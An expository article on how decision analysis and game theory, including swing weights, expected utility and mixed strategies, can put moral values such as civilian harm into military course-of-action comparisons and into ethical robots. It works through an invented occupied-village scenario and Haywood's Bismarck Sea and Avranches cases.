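# Moral values in the decision analysis and game theory of military planning, and in ethical robots

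## How military options are compared, and what an ethical robot is

Military planners choose between plans by weighing what each would achieve against the losses and resources it would involve. They can use decision analysis to score the options with weights and probabilities, and game theory to work out what to do when an opponent is choosing too. Both methods use utilities, numbers that express how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Since the late 2000s, researchers working with the US Army have tried to include moral considerations, above all harm to civilians, in these calculations, and roboticists have asked whether a machine could take such considerations into account when choosing what to do.

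### An occupied village

In *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) gave 141 people a problem modelled on the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. Two countries, Green and Purple, have skirmished for three years over a border province that Green controls. Each side has suffered about 2,500 combatant casualties, and each has a small nuclear arsenal that it has not used. Purple troops have now crossed the border, overrun an observation post and occupied a village. The villagers, some of whom sympathise with Green and some with Purple, are not allowed to leave.

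Green's leadership has found two ways to get the village back, and either is certain to work. Green can send a large force into the village, or it can bomb a major Purple base just across the border. The occupying troops depend on the base for supplies, and Purple has already moved its civilians away from it.

| | Ground assault on the village | Air strike on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Purple leaves the village | Certain | Certain |
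| Civilian casualties | About 700 (350 Green, 350 Purple) | None |
| Combatant casualties | About 65 (25 Green, 40 Purple) | 5,000, mostly Purple |
| Cultural sites | 2 destroyed | 10 landmarks damaged or destroyed |
| Essential utilities | At risk, no number given | 5 facilities damaged or destroyed |
| Escalation | Not mentioned | Purple likely to see a deliberate escalation |

A military count of casualties normally takes in the wounded as well as the dead, and the scenario gives no split between them.

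The air strike spares every civilian but causes 5,000 combatant casualties, as many as both armies together have suffered in three years of fighting. Which option looks worse depends on how much more a civilian counts than a soldier. Someone who counts all casualties alike will prefer the ground assault, which causes 765. If each civilian casualty counts as much as *w* combatant casualties, the two totals are equal when 700*w* + 65 = 5,000, which makes *w* about 7. Anyone who gives civilians a higher weight than that should prefer the air strike, on casualties alone. The calculation leaves out the landmarks, the utilities and the danger of a wider war between two nuclear powers, and a commander can't use it to decide whether 7 is too low.

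### The vocabulary of planning

The ground assault and the air strike are courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses between. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, an overview of how the US armed services plan together, each should come with an estimate of its costs, including casualties, and of its risks, timeline, resources and probability of success. The overview defines risk as the probability and consequence of harm to "something valued", but doesn't specify what is valued, so it could be a village. In the Army's planning handbook, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, comparing courses of action is step 5 of the process, with a decision matrix as the example, and approval is step 6. A moral score would therefore need no new procedure, because staff officers could add it to a table they already fill in.

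A utility is a number that expresses how strongly a decision maker prefers an outcome, on a scale that lets it be combined with probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Green commander assigns 1 to freeing the village without loss or harm to anyone, and 0 to a full-scale war with Purple. If she is indifferent between getting the ground assault's outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 98% chance of that rescue and a 2% chance of the war, the assault's outcome has a utility of 0.98 for her. The number describes her preference rather than measuring the outcome itself, as a casualty count does, so another commander may arrive at a different one.

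Game theory usually calls the utility a player gets from an outcome a payoff. Ryan and Coffey (2008), in *Games of Strategy*, define it as a number for how desirable an outcome is to a player "for whatever reason", which can include compassion for the villagers. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, say that game-theoretic models assume actors are rational and self-interested. Many applications do assume self-interest, but the definition of payoff doesn't require it, since a player who minds the deaths of strangers has lower payoffs when strangers die.

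A constraint is a rule that removes an option regardless of its other merits. If Green's government forbids any operation that planners expect to kill or injure more than 100 civilians, the ground assault is ruled out before any comparison, and it stays ruled out even if the air strike's toll rises to 50,000. A heavy weight on civilian harm doesn't guarantee this, because under any finite weight, a high enough toll from the air strike would make the ground assault the better option.

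### Nature and opponents

A commander may be uncertain about both the weather and what the enemy will decide. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theory treats all outcomes as "moves of nature", or external events. In a game, the outcome depends on the choices of several deliberating agents, so each has to judge what the others are likely to do from their payoffs and their rationality. A planner can assign a probability to cloud over the Purple base, but to predict Purple's response to a strike on the base, the planner has to reason about what Purple wants and what it expects Green to do next.

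The village case involves a game between Purple and Green, though it looks like a plain decision because Reed and colleagues fix the numbers in advance. The air strike causes no civilian casualties only because Purple, anticipating a Green response, had cleared its civilians from around the base. If Purple's leaders had reasoned that Green would never bomb a base with families living nearby, they might have kept the families there, and the moral comparison of Green's options would have been quite different.

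Choices within one army can also depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example in which each soldier in a line works out that the battle will probably go the same way whether he stays or runs, and that staying is more dangerous. If they all reason this way, they all run, although brave soldiers would each have preferred that everyone stand and fight. Armies respond by shooting deserters, which makes running at least as dangerous as staying. This threat changes the payoffs and therefore the rational choice. For a soldier who would be ashamed to run, shame lowers the payoff of running in the same way, even without a threat of execution.

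The standard introductions divide along the same line. *Decision Analysis for Management Judgment* (Goodwin and Wright 2026), now in its sixth edition, teaches managers and students to analyze options without advanced mathematics, and covers the psychological biases that distort unaided judgment. *Games of Strategy* (Dixit and Skeath 1999) has an early section on "Decisions versus Games" and a chapter on the Cuban missile crisis. Its sixth edition (Dixit, Skeath and McAdams 2025) is written for readers with high-school algebra and no prior game theory. In research on military ethics, Reed and Jones cite Goodwin and Wright for the weighted sum, and Dixit and Skeath for the kind of model they want to distinguish from their own subject.

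### Consequences, principles and the law of war

Utilities fit most easily with the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. Reed and colleagues explain that machine ethicists usually program this view as a weighted sum of the good and harm to everyone. A principle-based method starts from the kind of act, such as whether it breaks a promise or is intended to harm an innocent person. Machine ethicists largely regard adding up consequences as simple to program but incomplete. They think principles match human intuition better but are harder to program and more open to subjective interpretation. There is no agreement on which approach is best.

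Weights can represent principles as well as consequences. The philosopher W. D. Ross, whose 1930 list of duties Reed and colleagues draw on, held that duties such as keeping promises and not harming others are real but can give way to one another. A follower of Ross may therefore break a promise to save a life. Someone who takes the ban on killing innocents as absolute will instead treat it as a constraint.

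Three principles of the law of war recur in this field. Distinction requires armies to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Necessity permits the force an army needs to defeat its enemy, unless the law otherwise forbids it. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

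Reed and colleagues define necessity and proportionality in their own way. Necessity, for them, also depends on whether attempts at a peaceful resolution have failed, and they judge proportionality by comparing the damage an operation does with the damage the aggression did. They designed the village case so that the ground assault violates a principle against harming civilians, while the air strike violates their version of proportionality by causing 5,000 casualties in response to the seizure of one village. The legal test of proportionality counts only harm to civilians and civilian property, so harm to the Purple soldiers would not count. The ground assault would raise harder legal questions than the air strike.

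### Machines that act and tools that advise

An ethical robot is a machine that explicitly takes moral or legal considerations into account in choosing what to do. A factory press that stops when a hand gets in the way is safe by design, but it isn't an ethical robot, because nothing in it represents the value of the hand. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, and autonomy as the capacity to operate without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. By these definitions, a Predator drone is a robot to the extent that it handles its own navigation, while a remote-controlled toy car is not.

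Following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, Lin and colleagues want a robot that behaves better on the battlefield than humans do, and in particular breaks the laws of war less often, but they do not require it to be infallible. They admit that this looks like a low standard, and survey evidence suggests that it is one. Reed and Jones cite a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Around three in ten in each group had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Reed and Jones report Arkin's argument that a robot can have better sensors than a soldier and feels no anger, and that engineers can design it not to distort new evidence to fit old beliefs. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected in 2008 that no computer system could tell combatants from innocents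 at close quarters. His objection concerns perception, but even a robot that perceived perfectly would need some way to rank the ground assault against the air strike.

The same survey is an equally good argument for software that a human consults. Such consultation was the immediate purpose of the Metric of Evil, an Army-sponsored model that compares two courses of action by a weighted count of harms, and of its successor, the Relative Ethical Violation model, which compares them by the principles each violates. The commander still makes the decision, and she has to consider military effectiveness and logistics, which the ethical models leave out. She can rerun the calculation with different inputs, for example to see what changes if the assault spares the cultural sites, or she can reject both options and look for another. One participant in the survey by Reed and colleagues remarked that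 there were often much better courses of action than the two offered.

Reed and Jones think the authority of such a tool's output has special moral significance. When a program gives a verdict without reasons, some users will distrust it, and credulous ones will trust it without checking. This problem doesn't arise inside a robot, which acts on the score automatically, but the robot's conduct then depends entirely on whether the score is reliable.

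Bruce McLaren built two programs that identify the ethically relevant features of a case and leave the judgment to the user. He argued that any program that makes the judgment itself must oversimplify its inputs. A commander can work with a list of considerations, but a robot that has to fire or hold its fire needs a judgment, so its decision can't take into account whatever the simplification left out.

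In practice, an advisory score has the same effect as one inside a robot if commanders never overrule it. Reed and Jones quote S. M. Ornstein's 1987 warning that a person who only watches a meter, and pushes a button when the needle goes from green to red, takes part in a way that is "merely symbolic". They add, from experience with software for hospital nurse managers, that users tend to read a red or green display as a certain conclusion. Whether the score is for a commander or a robot, someone has to decide before the software runs how 700 civilian casualties compare with 5,000 combatant ones.

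### Can moral values be utilities?

That question combines several questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. One is whether anyone can write the number down. A commander can if they have consistent preferences and would accept some rate of exchange between civilian and combatant casualties, as in the example with a weight of 7. It is much less clear that any number will work for a commander who refuses every such exchange.

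In the village case, a weight of 7.0 selects the ground assault and a weight of 7.1 selects the air strike. Both weights are mathematically acceptable, but at most one gives the right verdict. Researchers can adjust a weight until a model agrees with a panel of experts, but that shows only what the experts think, not whether the verdict is right.

Reed and Jones point out that the Metric of Evil's output holds only relative to a particular baseline morality, that of the analyst or of the society considering the action. In the village case that society is Green. Half of the expected civilian casualties of the ground assault are Purple immigrants, and most of the combatant casualties of the air strike are also Purple, but none of these people would have had a say in the weight.

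## Scoring courses of action with weights and probabilities

Decision analysis can combine casualties, damage to landmarks and public utilities, and the danger of a wider war in a single score. Goodwin and Wright first teach SMART, the Simple Multi-attribute Rating Technique, which Ward Edwards proposed in 1971. An analyst lists the options and the attributes that matter to the decision maker, scores every option on every attribute, weights the attributes, and adds up the weighted scores. The analyst then checks how much the figures could change before a different option scored highest. SMART normally treats the outcome of each option as known. When outcomes are uncertain, the analyst also needs probabilities and utilities.

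### Attributes and scores

Green's planners could list five attributes: civilian casualties, combatant casualties, cultural sites, essential utilities and escalation. Getting Purple out of the village isn't on the list because both plans are certain to do that, and an attribute on which the options are equal can't affect the choice. Goodwin and Wright also warn against counting the same concern twice. If the planners care about power and water only because people need them, they should count the loss as damage to utilities or as harm to civilians, not both.

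On each attribute the best available option scores 100 and the worst scores 0. An option in between gets a score for how much of the improvement from worst to best it achieves, as the decision maker sees it. The zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. A score of 80 is therefore not "twice as good" as a score of 40, although a rise from 0 to 80 is worth twice as much as a rise from 0 to 40. The overall value of an option is a weighted sum:

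*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the score of option *a* on attribute *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 1.

With two options, every score is either 0 or 100. The air strike scores 100 on civilian casualties and 0 on the other four attributes, assuming that the assault would damage fewer than five utilities and carry less risk of escalation. The assault has the opposite scores. The strike's total therefore equals the weight on civilian casualties, and it wins only if that weight exceeds 50%, which is more than the other four weights combined.

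### What a weight measures

The obvious way to set weights, asking how important each attribute is, can lead to a bad choice. Goodwin and Wright give the example of a business owner choosing between two offices. Office X has 400 square feet and is right beside his customers, while office Y has 402 square feet and is 15 miles away. The owner thinks floor area is five times as important as distance. Y scores better on area, so it gets 500 points against 100 for X, and the owner moves 15 miles from his customers to gain two square feet.

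Swing weights avoid this. The decision maker imagines an option that has, for each attribute, the worst level found among the available options. She then chooses the attribute she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and she rates the other swings against it. In the village case, the imaginary plan would cause 700 civilian and 5,000 combatant casualties, damage ten landmarks and five utilities, and risk a wider war. The weights below are invented.

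| Attribute | Swing from worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | 700 to 0 | 100 | 55.6% |
| Combatant casualties | 5,000 to 65 | 50 | 27.8% |
| Escalation | Likely to unlikely | 20 | 11.1% |
| Cultural sites | 10 to 2 | 5 | 2.8% |
| Essential utilities | 5 to fewer | 5 | 2.8% |

The strike scores higher, 55.6 to 44.4. If each casualty of a given kind counts the same, this commander values a civilian casualty at 100/700 of a point and a combatant casualty at 50/4,935 of a point, so a civilian casualty counts about 14 times as much as a combatant casualty.

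If the assault would injure or kill 7 civilians instead of 700, the swing is a hundred times smaller, so it gets 1 point instead of 100, and the civilian weight falls to 1/81, or 1.2%. The assault then easily outscores the strike. A staff that kept the old weight of 55.6%, on the ground that civilians are just as important as before, would still choose the strike and accept 4,935 extra combatant casualties to spare seven civilians. Lowering the weight doesn't lower the value of a civilian, because both weights express the same rate of 14 combatants to one civilian.

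Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that weights depend on both importance and range, and that many analysts mistakenly consider only importance. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, for instance from 0 to 1,000 civilian casualties, whatever the options are. The score then changes with the expected toll, and the weight can stay the same. This would suit an army that wanted one moral policy for many operations.

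### Testing the result

The strike's lead in the village case is small. The other four swings total 80 points, so the plans tie if the civilian swing drops from 100 to 80, which values a civilian at about 11 combatants instead of 14. On casualties alone the tie came at 7, and the landmarks, the utilities and the risk of escalation account for the difference. The plans also tie if the commander keeps her rate of 14 but the assault would cause 560 civilian casualties. Neither change is large, and a commander who saw these figures would know she had to think harder about the weight and get a better estimate of civilian casualties.

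In many problems, the winning option is much less sensitive to the weights. The owner in Goodwin and Wright's main example gives turnover a weight of 81%, and the office that offers him the most benefits would stay on top unless that weight fell to about 52%. Such results encouraged Edwards and F. Hutton Barron to propose a shortcut called SMARTER, in which the decision maker only ranks the swings and a formula supplies the weights. In simulations, SMARTER picked the same option as SMART in 75–87% of cases. With five attributes, however, the formula always gives the top-ranked attribute a weight of 45.7%. A commander who ranked civilian casualties first would therefore end up with the ground assault, however much more important she considered them than the other attributes.

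Goodwin and Wright value the analysis for the understanding it brings, which may include ideas for better options, and don't regard the winning score as the answer. Suppose Green can negotiate the release of some villagers before a slower assault, which would then cause 200 civilian and 500 combatant casualties and otherwise do no more harm than the original assault. Scored in proportion to the numbers, the new plan gets 71 on civilian casualties, 91 on combatant casualties and about 82 overall, far ahead of both rivals. A commander might instead feel that the first 200 civilian casualties are as bad as the next 500. The plan would then score 50 on civilian casualties but still win with about 70 overall.

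### When adding is legitimate

The sum is meaningful only if the decision maker's preferences meet certain conditions. She must be able to compare any two improvements, and her comparisons must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. No outcome may be infinitely good or infinitely bad. A commander who refuses to compare civilian with combatant casualties, or who regards killing a civilian as infinitely bad, can't use the method.

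Adding weighted scores also requires mutual preference independence, which means that the decision maker's preferences on one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others. Goodwin and Wright give a counterexample of a holidaymaker who wants an outdoor pool in a hot climate and an indoor one in a cold climate. With three or more attributes, the trade-off between any two must also not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose that a commander would accept ten combatant casualties to spare one civilian in a border skirmish, but only two in a general war, when she is short of soldiers. Her trade-off between combatant and civilian casualties depends on the level of escalation, so no fixed set of weights can represent it.

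Attributes can also reinforce each other. The village's cultural sites may be worth more to a commander if the villagers survive to use them. An analyst can sometimes account for this by redefining the attributes, for example by replacing two with "survival of the village as a community". If that doesn't work, the analyst can add a term that multiplies two scores. Goodwin and Wright mention this multiplicative model but don't treat it in detail, because few people use it.

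### Uncertain outcomes

The casualty figures would be less certain in real planning than in the scenario. Planners could set out the possibilities in a decision tree, which has a branch for each option. Each option then branches into the things that might happen next, with their probabilities. The table shows a small tree for the village, with invented numbers. As before, a utility of 1 stands for freeing the village without harm to anyone, and 0 for a full-scale war.

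| Option | What happens | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground assault | About 700 civilian casualties | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Ground assault | Longer fighting, about 1,500 civilian casualties | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Air strike | Purple withdraws and the conflict stays limited | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Air strike | Full-scale war | 0.02 | 0 |

The expected utility of the assault is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.974. For the strike it is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.970. The assault is slightly better, although the strike's most likely result is the one the commander likes best of the four. She should switch to the strike if she thinks the chance of war is below about 1.6%. Escalation is now a separate branch of the tree, so it must not also reduce the utility of the strike's good outcome.

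Goodwin and Wright explain how to obtain the utilities using the example of a businesswoman choosing a venue for an exhibition. The Luxuria Hotel offers a 60% chance of a $30,000 profit and a 40% chance of $11,000. The Maxima Center offers even chances of gaining $60,000 and losing $10,000. The Center earns more on average, $25,000 against $22,400, but is riskier. An analyst gives the best result, the $60,000 gain, a utility of 1 and the worst, the $10,000 loss, a utility of 0. The analyst then asks the businesswoman whether she would prefer $30,000 for certain or a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of the best result and a 30% chance of the worst. She chooses the money. When the chance of the best result rises to 90% she chooses the ticket, and at 85% she is indifferent, so $30,000 has a utility of 0.85. Her answers to similar questions give $11,000 a utility of 0.60. The hotel's expected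 utility is therefore 0.75 and the Center's is 0.5, so she should book the hotel.

The Green commander's comparison of certain casualties with a small risk of war is harder. War is so much worse than anything else in the tree that the other outcomes all have utilities near 1, and the choice depends on differences of a hundredth or less. Goodwin and Wright note that people have trouble thinking in probabilities such as 0.90 and 0.95, let alone 0.98 and 0.99. Many analysts ask instead for the sure amount that is worth as much as a fifty-fifty gamble. But the two methods tend to give different utilities, and Goodwin and Wright advise against fifty-fifty gambles when the real decision involves very small probabilities.

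The wording of a question can also change the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would "save 200" for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. A commander who answered like this would have no settled utility for casualties until she noticed and resolved the conflict. Goodwin and Wright therefore recommend asking the question in several ways and discussing any inconsistencies with the decision maker.

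Many analysts skip the elicitation and average ordinary value scores, which take no account of attitudes to risk. Goodwin and Wright cite a survey of 20 years of published applications, two-thirds of which used expected values and reported no assessment of risk attitude. Howard Raiffa, a leading proponent of utility, called this use of value scores wrong in theory but "a relatively benign mistake in practice". The mistake is more serious when one possible outcome is a war between nuclear powers.

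A commander who doesn't trust any of the probabilities could use maximin and choose the option whose worst result is best. She would choose the assault because its worst result, 1,500 civilian casualties, is better than full-scale war, however unlikely the war is. Goodwin and Wright consider this rule too cautious for most decisions, but think it may be appropriate for public safety. Their example is a cheaper food-processing method with a one in ten thousand chance of killing the entire population.

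Several attributes and uncertainty can occur together, and the commander may then want separate utility functions for civilian casualties (*x*₁) and combatant casualties (*x*₂). Goodwin and Wright combine them as

*u*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *k*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *k*₂*u*(*x*₂) + *k*₃*u*(*x*₁)*u*(*x*₂), with *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ = 1.

This requires mutual utility independence. Her preferences between gambles on civilian casualties must not depend on the number of combatant casualties when that number is the same in every gamble, and vice versa. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ sum to 1, the last term disappears, leaving a weighted sum of the two utilities.

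### The Army's decision matrix

The US military has used SMART mainly to choose equipment. According to Goodwin and Wright, critics had complained that its purchases of major systems lacked a clear rationale. When the Army's air defence community needed the most cost-effective mix of low-altitude weapons, technical experts and senior officers ranked the alternatives on many criteria, including flexibility at night, refuelling and the ability to defeat enemy fixed-wing aircraft. The model helped to depoliticise the decision where several organisations were involved. The criteria Goodwin and Wright name all concern performance, but the group could have scored harm to civilians in the same way.

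Staffs who plan operations have a simpler tool, the decision matrix. *Tactical Decision Making* (Davis, 1993), a thesis at the Army's staff college, describes the generic version, which has a row for each criterion and a column for each course of action. The staff rank the courses on each criterion and add up the ranks. Davis reviewed the literature and found no agreement on how to select or use the criteria.

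In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to its *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in its instructions for weighting criteria. That year Captain Jonathan Schropfer wrote in *Army Chemical Review* that staffs commonly weight the criteria improperly and get incorrect results. For example, suppose that rank 1 is best, the lowest total wins, plan A is better on the more important of two criteria, and plan B is better on the other. If the staff double the ranks on the more important criterion, A wins by 4 to 5, but if they double the ranks on the other by mistake, B wins by the same margin. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) superseded the planning chapters of the 2014 manual.

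Even with the multipliers in the right rows, ranking discards the size of the differences. In the village case the assault ranks second on civilian casualties and first on the other four criteria, for a total of 6 against the strike's 9. To reverse the result, the staff would have to multiply the civilian row by more than 4. Officers who thought civilian casualties three times as important as any other criterion would still recommend the assault. With a multiplier of 5, they would recommend the strike whether the assault threatened 700 civilians or 7, since the assault would rank second on civilian casualties in both cases.

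The number of rows the staff draw up also affects the scores. Splitting civilian casualties into killed and wounded, and counting both, would raise the total weight of harm to civilians without anyone having decided to raise it. Goodwin and Wright report experiments in which the weights people gave an attribute changed when it was split into parts.

The options being scored may not be serious. Brender (2025) draws on his experience teaching the planning process to argue in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that selecting a course of action feels redundant to staffs who are used to producing the one they were directed to produce, plus two "throwaways". A moral criterion is of little use in such a comparison, because the preferred plan may cause less harm than the throwaways but far more than a plan that nobody drew up.

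### Simple sums and expert judgement

An officer might reasonably ask why anyone should trust a weighted sum over an experienced commander. The best-known answer comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information, including sums whose weights nobody had tried to get right. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual result, where 1 would be perfect.

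| What was to be predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
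| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses by a formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only the size of the random weights was random. Dawes and a colleague first put all the variables on a common scale and made sure each counted in the right direction, so that better test scores always raised the prediction. The best-fitting weights have an advantage because they are fitted to the same data they predict. When researchers fitted weights to one set of people and tested them on another, equal weights did better than the fitted weights in all three student comparisons.

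Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features did.

Later results are more mixed. Goodwin and Wright describe a study in which committees of loan officers judged borrowers' financial distress better than a statistical model did, though the committees also had the borrowers' financial statements for the previous three years. People can react to rare facts that a formula leaves out. Someone who knows that a man has just broken his leg can correct a forecast that he will go to the theatre tonight. A commander may know something equally decisive about the village, such as that Purple has moved families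 back to the base.

Moral cases also call for caution because the choice of weights can change the result. Dawes points out that the exact weights matter little as long as the variables aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank most cases similarly. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the two sums aren't correlated at all. Hard moral choices tend to involve negative correlations, because they are hard when an option that is good in one respect is bad in another. In the village case, the assault would win by 80 to 20 with equal weights, but the strike would win with the commander's invented weights.

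Dawes describes one decision with an obvious moral side. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was more likely to stop a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three factors equally. The highest-scoring bullet was more effective at stopping people than the standard one, and less likely to injure them or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

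Equal weights in effect gave avoiding harm two-thirds of the total weight, because the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. But the case for replacing the old bullet didn't depend on weights, since the new one was better on every count. Weights were needed only to choose among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping effectiveness and harm. Choosing between the two plans for the village also requires weights, because neither plan is better in every respect.

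In discussing the Metric of Evil, which uses a weighted sum of harms, Reed and Jones cite Dawes's work as a sign of what simple models could add to ethical decisions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Dawes could tell that the sums were better than the experts by checking both against outcomes such as a student's grades or a patient's survival. Reed and Jones explain that there is no authoritative source for the relative evil of two military actions, so the model can be checked only against the judgements of the experts it was designed to match.

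## Military game theory

The decision tree for the village gave the air strike a 2% chance of starting a full-scale war, as though Purple's reply were random. An analyst using game theory treats the reply as Purple's choice and works out what each side would do given that the other reasons the same way.

A game consists of players, their strategies and their payoffs, or utilities. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number gives both players' payoffs for each outcome, and the first player wants to maximize it while the second wants to minimize it.

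### The Bismarck Sea

Oliver Haywood, a US Air Force colonel, wrote about game theory in the Air University Quarterly Review (1950). His *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) analysed two decisions from the Second World War.

In early 1943 the Japanese were about to send a convoy from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. According to *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016), the Americans knew the convoy's starting point, destination and date from radio intercepts, but not its route. The convoy could sail north of New Britain, where rain and poor visibility were likely, or south of it, where the weather would be clear. The voyage would take three days either way. General George Kenney had orders to destroy the convoy and had to concentrate his aircraft on one side of the island. The table shows how many days of bombing he could expect.

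| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Search north** | 2 days | 2 days |
| **Search south** | 1 day | 3 days |

In *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, a Hungarian article on Haywood's influence, Koudela explains the numbers. If both sides went north, the Americans would need a day to find the ships in the rain. If Kenney searched north and the convoy went south, his aircraft would find it easily but lose a day moving across. If he searched south and the convoy went north, he would lose two days because of the distance and the weather. If both went south, he could start bombing almost at once.

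By maximin, Kenney should search north, because that guarantees two days of bombing and searching south guarantees only one. The Japanese wanted as few days of bombing as possible, so they had to compare the highest number in each column, which is two for the northern route and three for the southern. They should therefore also go north, and both sides did.

Kenney could reach the same answer without being pessimistic. The northern route is never worse for the Japanese than the southern one, and it is better for them if he searches south, so game theorists say that it dominates the southern route. Kenney can see this too, so he should expect the convoy in the north and compare two days of bombing if he searches north with one if he searches south.

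The two northern choices form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If a spy had told Kenney that the convoy would sail north, he would still have searched there. Haywood used the case to show that, in a game like this, knowing the enemy's intention helps only if the enemy is about to make a mistake.

The Japanese suffered a crushing defeat, but Koudela doesn't blame their choice of route. A similar operation had succeeded two months earlier, and the Japanese didn't know that the Americans had a new bombing technique. If the technique doubled the damage from a day's bombing, every number in the table would double, and north would still be the best choice for both sides. Staying in port might have been better, but the table doesn't include that option.

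### Mixed strategies

Many games have no equilibrium of this simple kind. Suppose neither of Green's plans for the village is certain to work, and Purple has one reserve of troops and anti-aircraft guns, which it can send to either the village or the base. The invented numbers below are Green's percentage chances of getting the village back within a week.

| | Purple reinforces the village | Purple reinforces the base |
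|---|---|---|
| **Ground assault** | 40 | 90 |
| **Air strike** | 80 | 50 |

Green's maximin choice is the air strike, which has at least a 50% chance of success. But if Purple expects the strike, it will reinforce the base. Green would then prefer the assault, so Purple would prefer to reinforce the village, and Green would go back to the strike. In every cell, one side would have done better by choosing differently.

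Green can do better by choosing at random. If it orders the assault with probability *p*, its chance of success is 80 − 40*p* percent when Purple has reinforced the village and 50 + 40*p* percent when Purple has reinforced the base. The two are equal at *p* = 3/8, which gives Green a 65% chance whatever Purple does. Purple can keep Green's chance from rising above 65% by tossing a coin to decide which site to reinforce.

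A mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities, as Green does here. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) gives two general results. By the minimax theorem, a two-player zero-sum game has a value if the players can use mixed strategies. This value, 65 in this game, is the expected payoff when both play as well as possible. Games that aren't zero-sum need not have a single value, but by Nash's theorem they have at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

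### Avranches

Haywood's second case has no equilibrium in a single cell either. In August 1944, American forces had broken out of Normandy through a narrow gap by the sea at Avranches. General Omar Bradley could use his reserves to reinforce the gap, send them east to harass or cut off a German retreat, or hold them in place for a day. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. These outcomes had no natural unit, so Haywood ranked them. The numbers below run from 1, the worst outcome for Bradley, to 6, the best.

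| | Von Kluge attacks | Von Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforce the gap** | 2 (gap holds) | 3 (weak pressure on the retreat) |
| **Send reserves east** | 1 (Germans close the gap) | 5 (strong pressure) |
| **Hold for a day** | 6 (gap holds, Germans encircled) | 4 (moderate pressure) |

Bradley's maximin choice is to hold, which guarantees him at least moderate pressure on a retreat. Von Kluge's cautious choice is to withdraw, because Bradley can then get no more than strong pressure. The two guarantees differ, so each general would gain from knowing the other's plan. Von Kluge wanted to withdraw, but Hitler ordered him to attack. The Germans suffered catastrophic losses, and von Kluge killed himself.

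American doctrine at the time told commanders to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success, given what the enemy could do. Haywood saw an analogy between this doctrine and maximin. He called the doctrine conservative because a commander who prepares for everything the enemy can do judges each plan largely by its worst result. The alternative was to act on an estimate of what the enemy intended, and Haywood thought game theory could help a commander see what he would risk by doing so.

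At Avranches, sending the reserves east risked letting the Germans close the gap. If the numbers in the table were utilities, going east would be better than holding only if Bradley was more than 83% sure that von Kluge would withdraw rather than attack. If losing the gap had a utility of −20 instead of 1, he would have to be more than 96% sure. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so a commander can't work out from the order alone how confident he needs to be.

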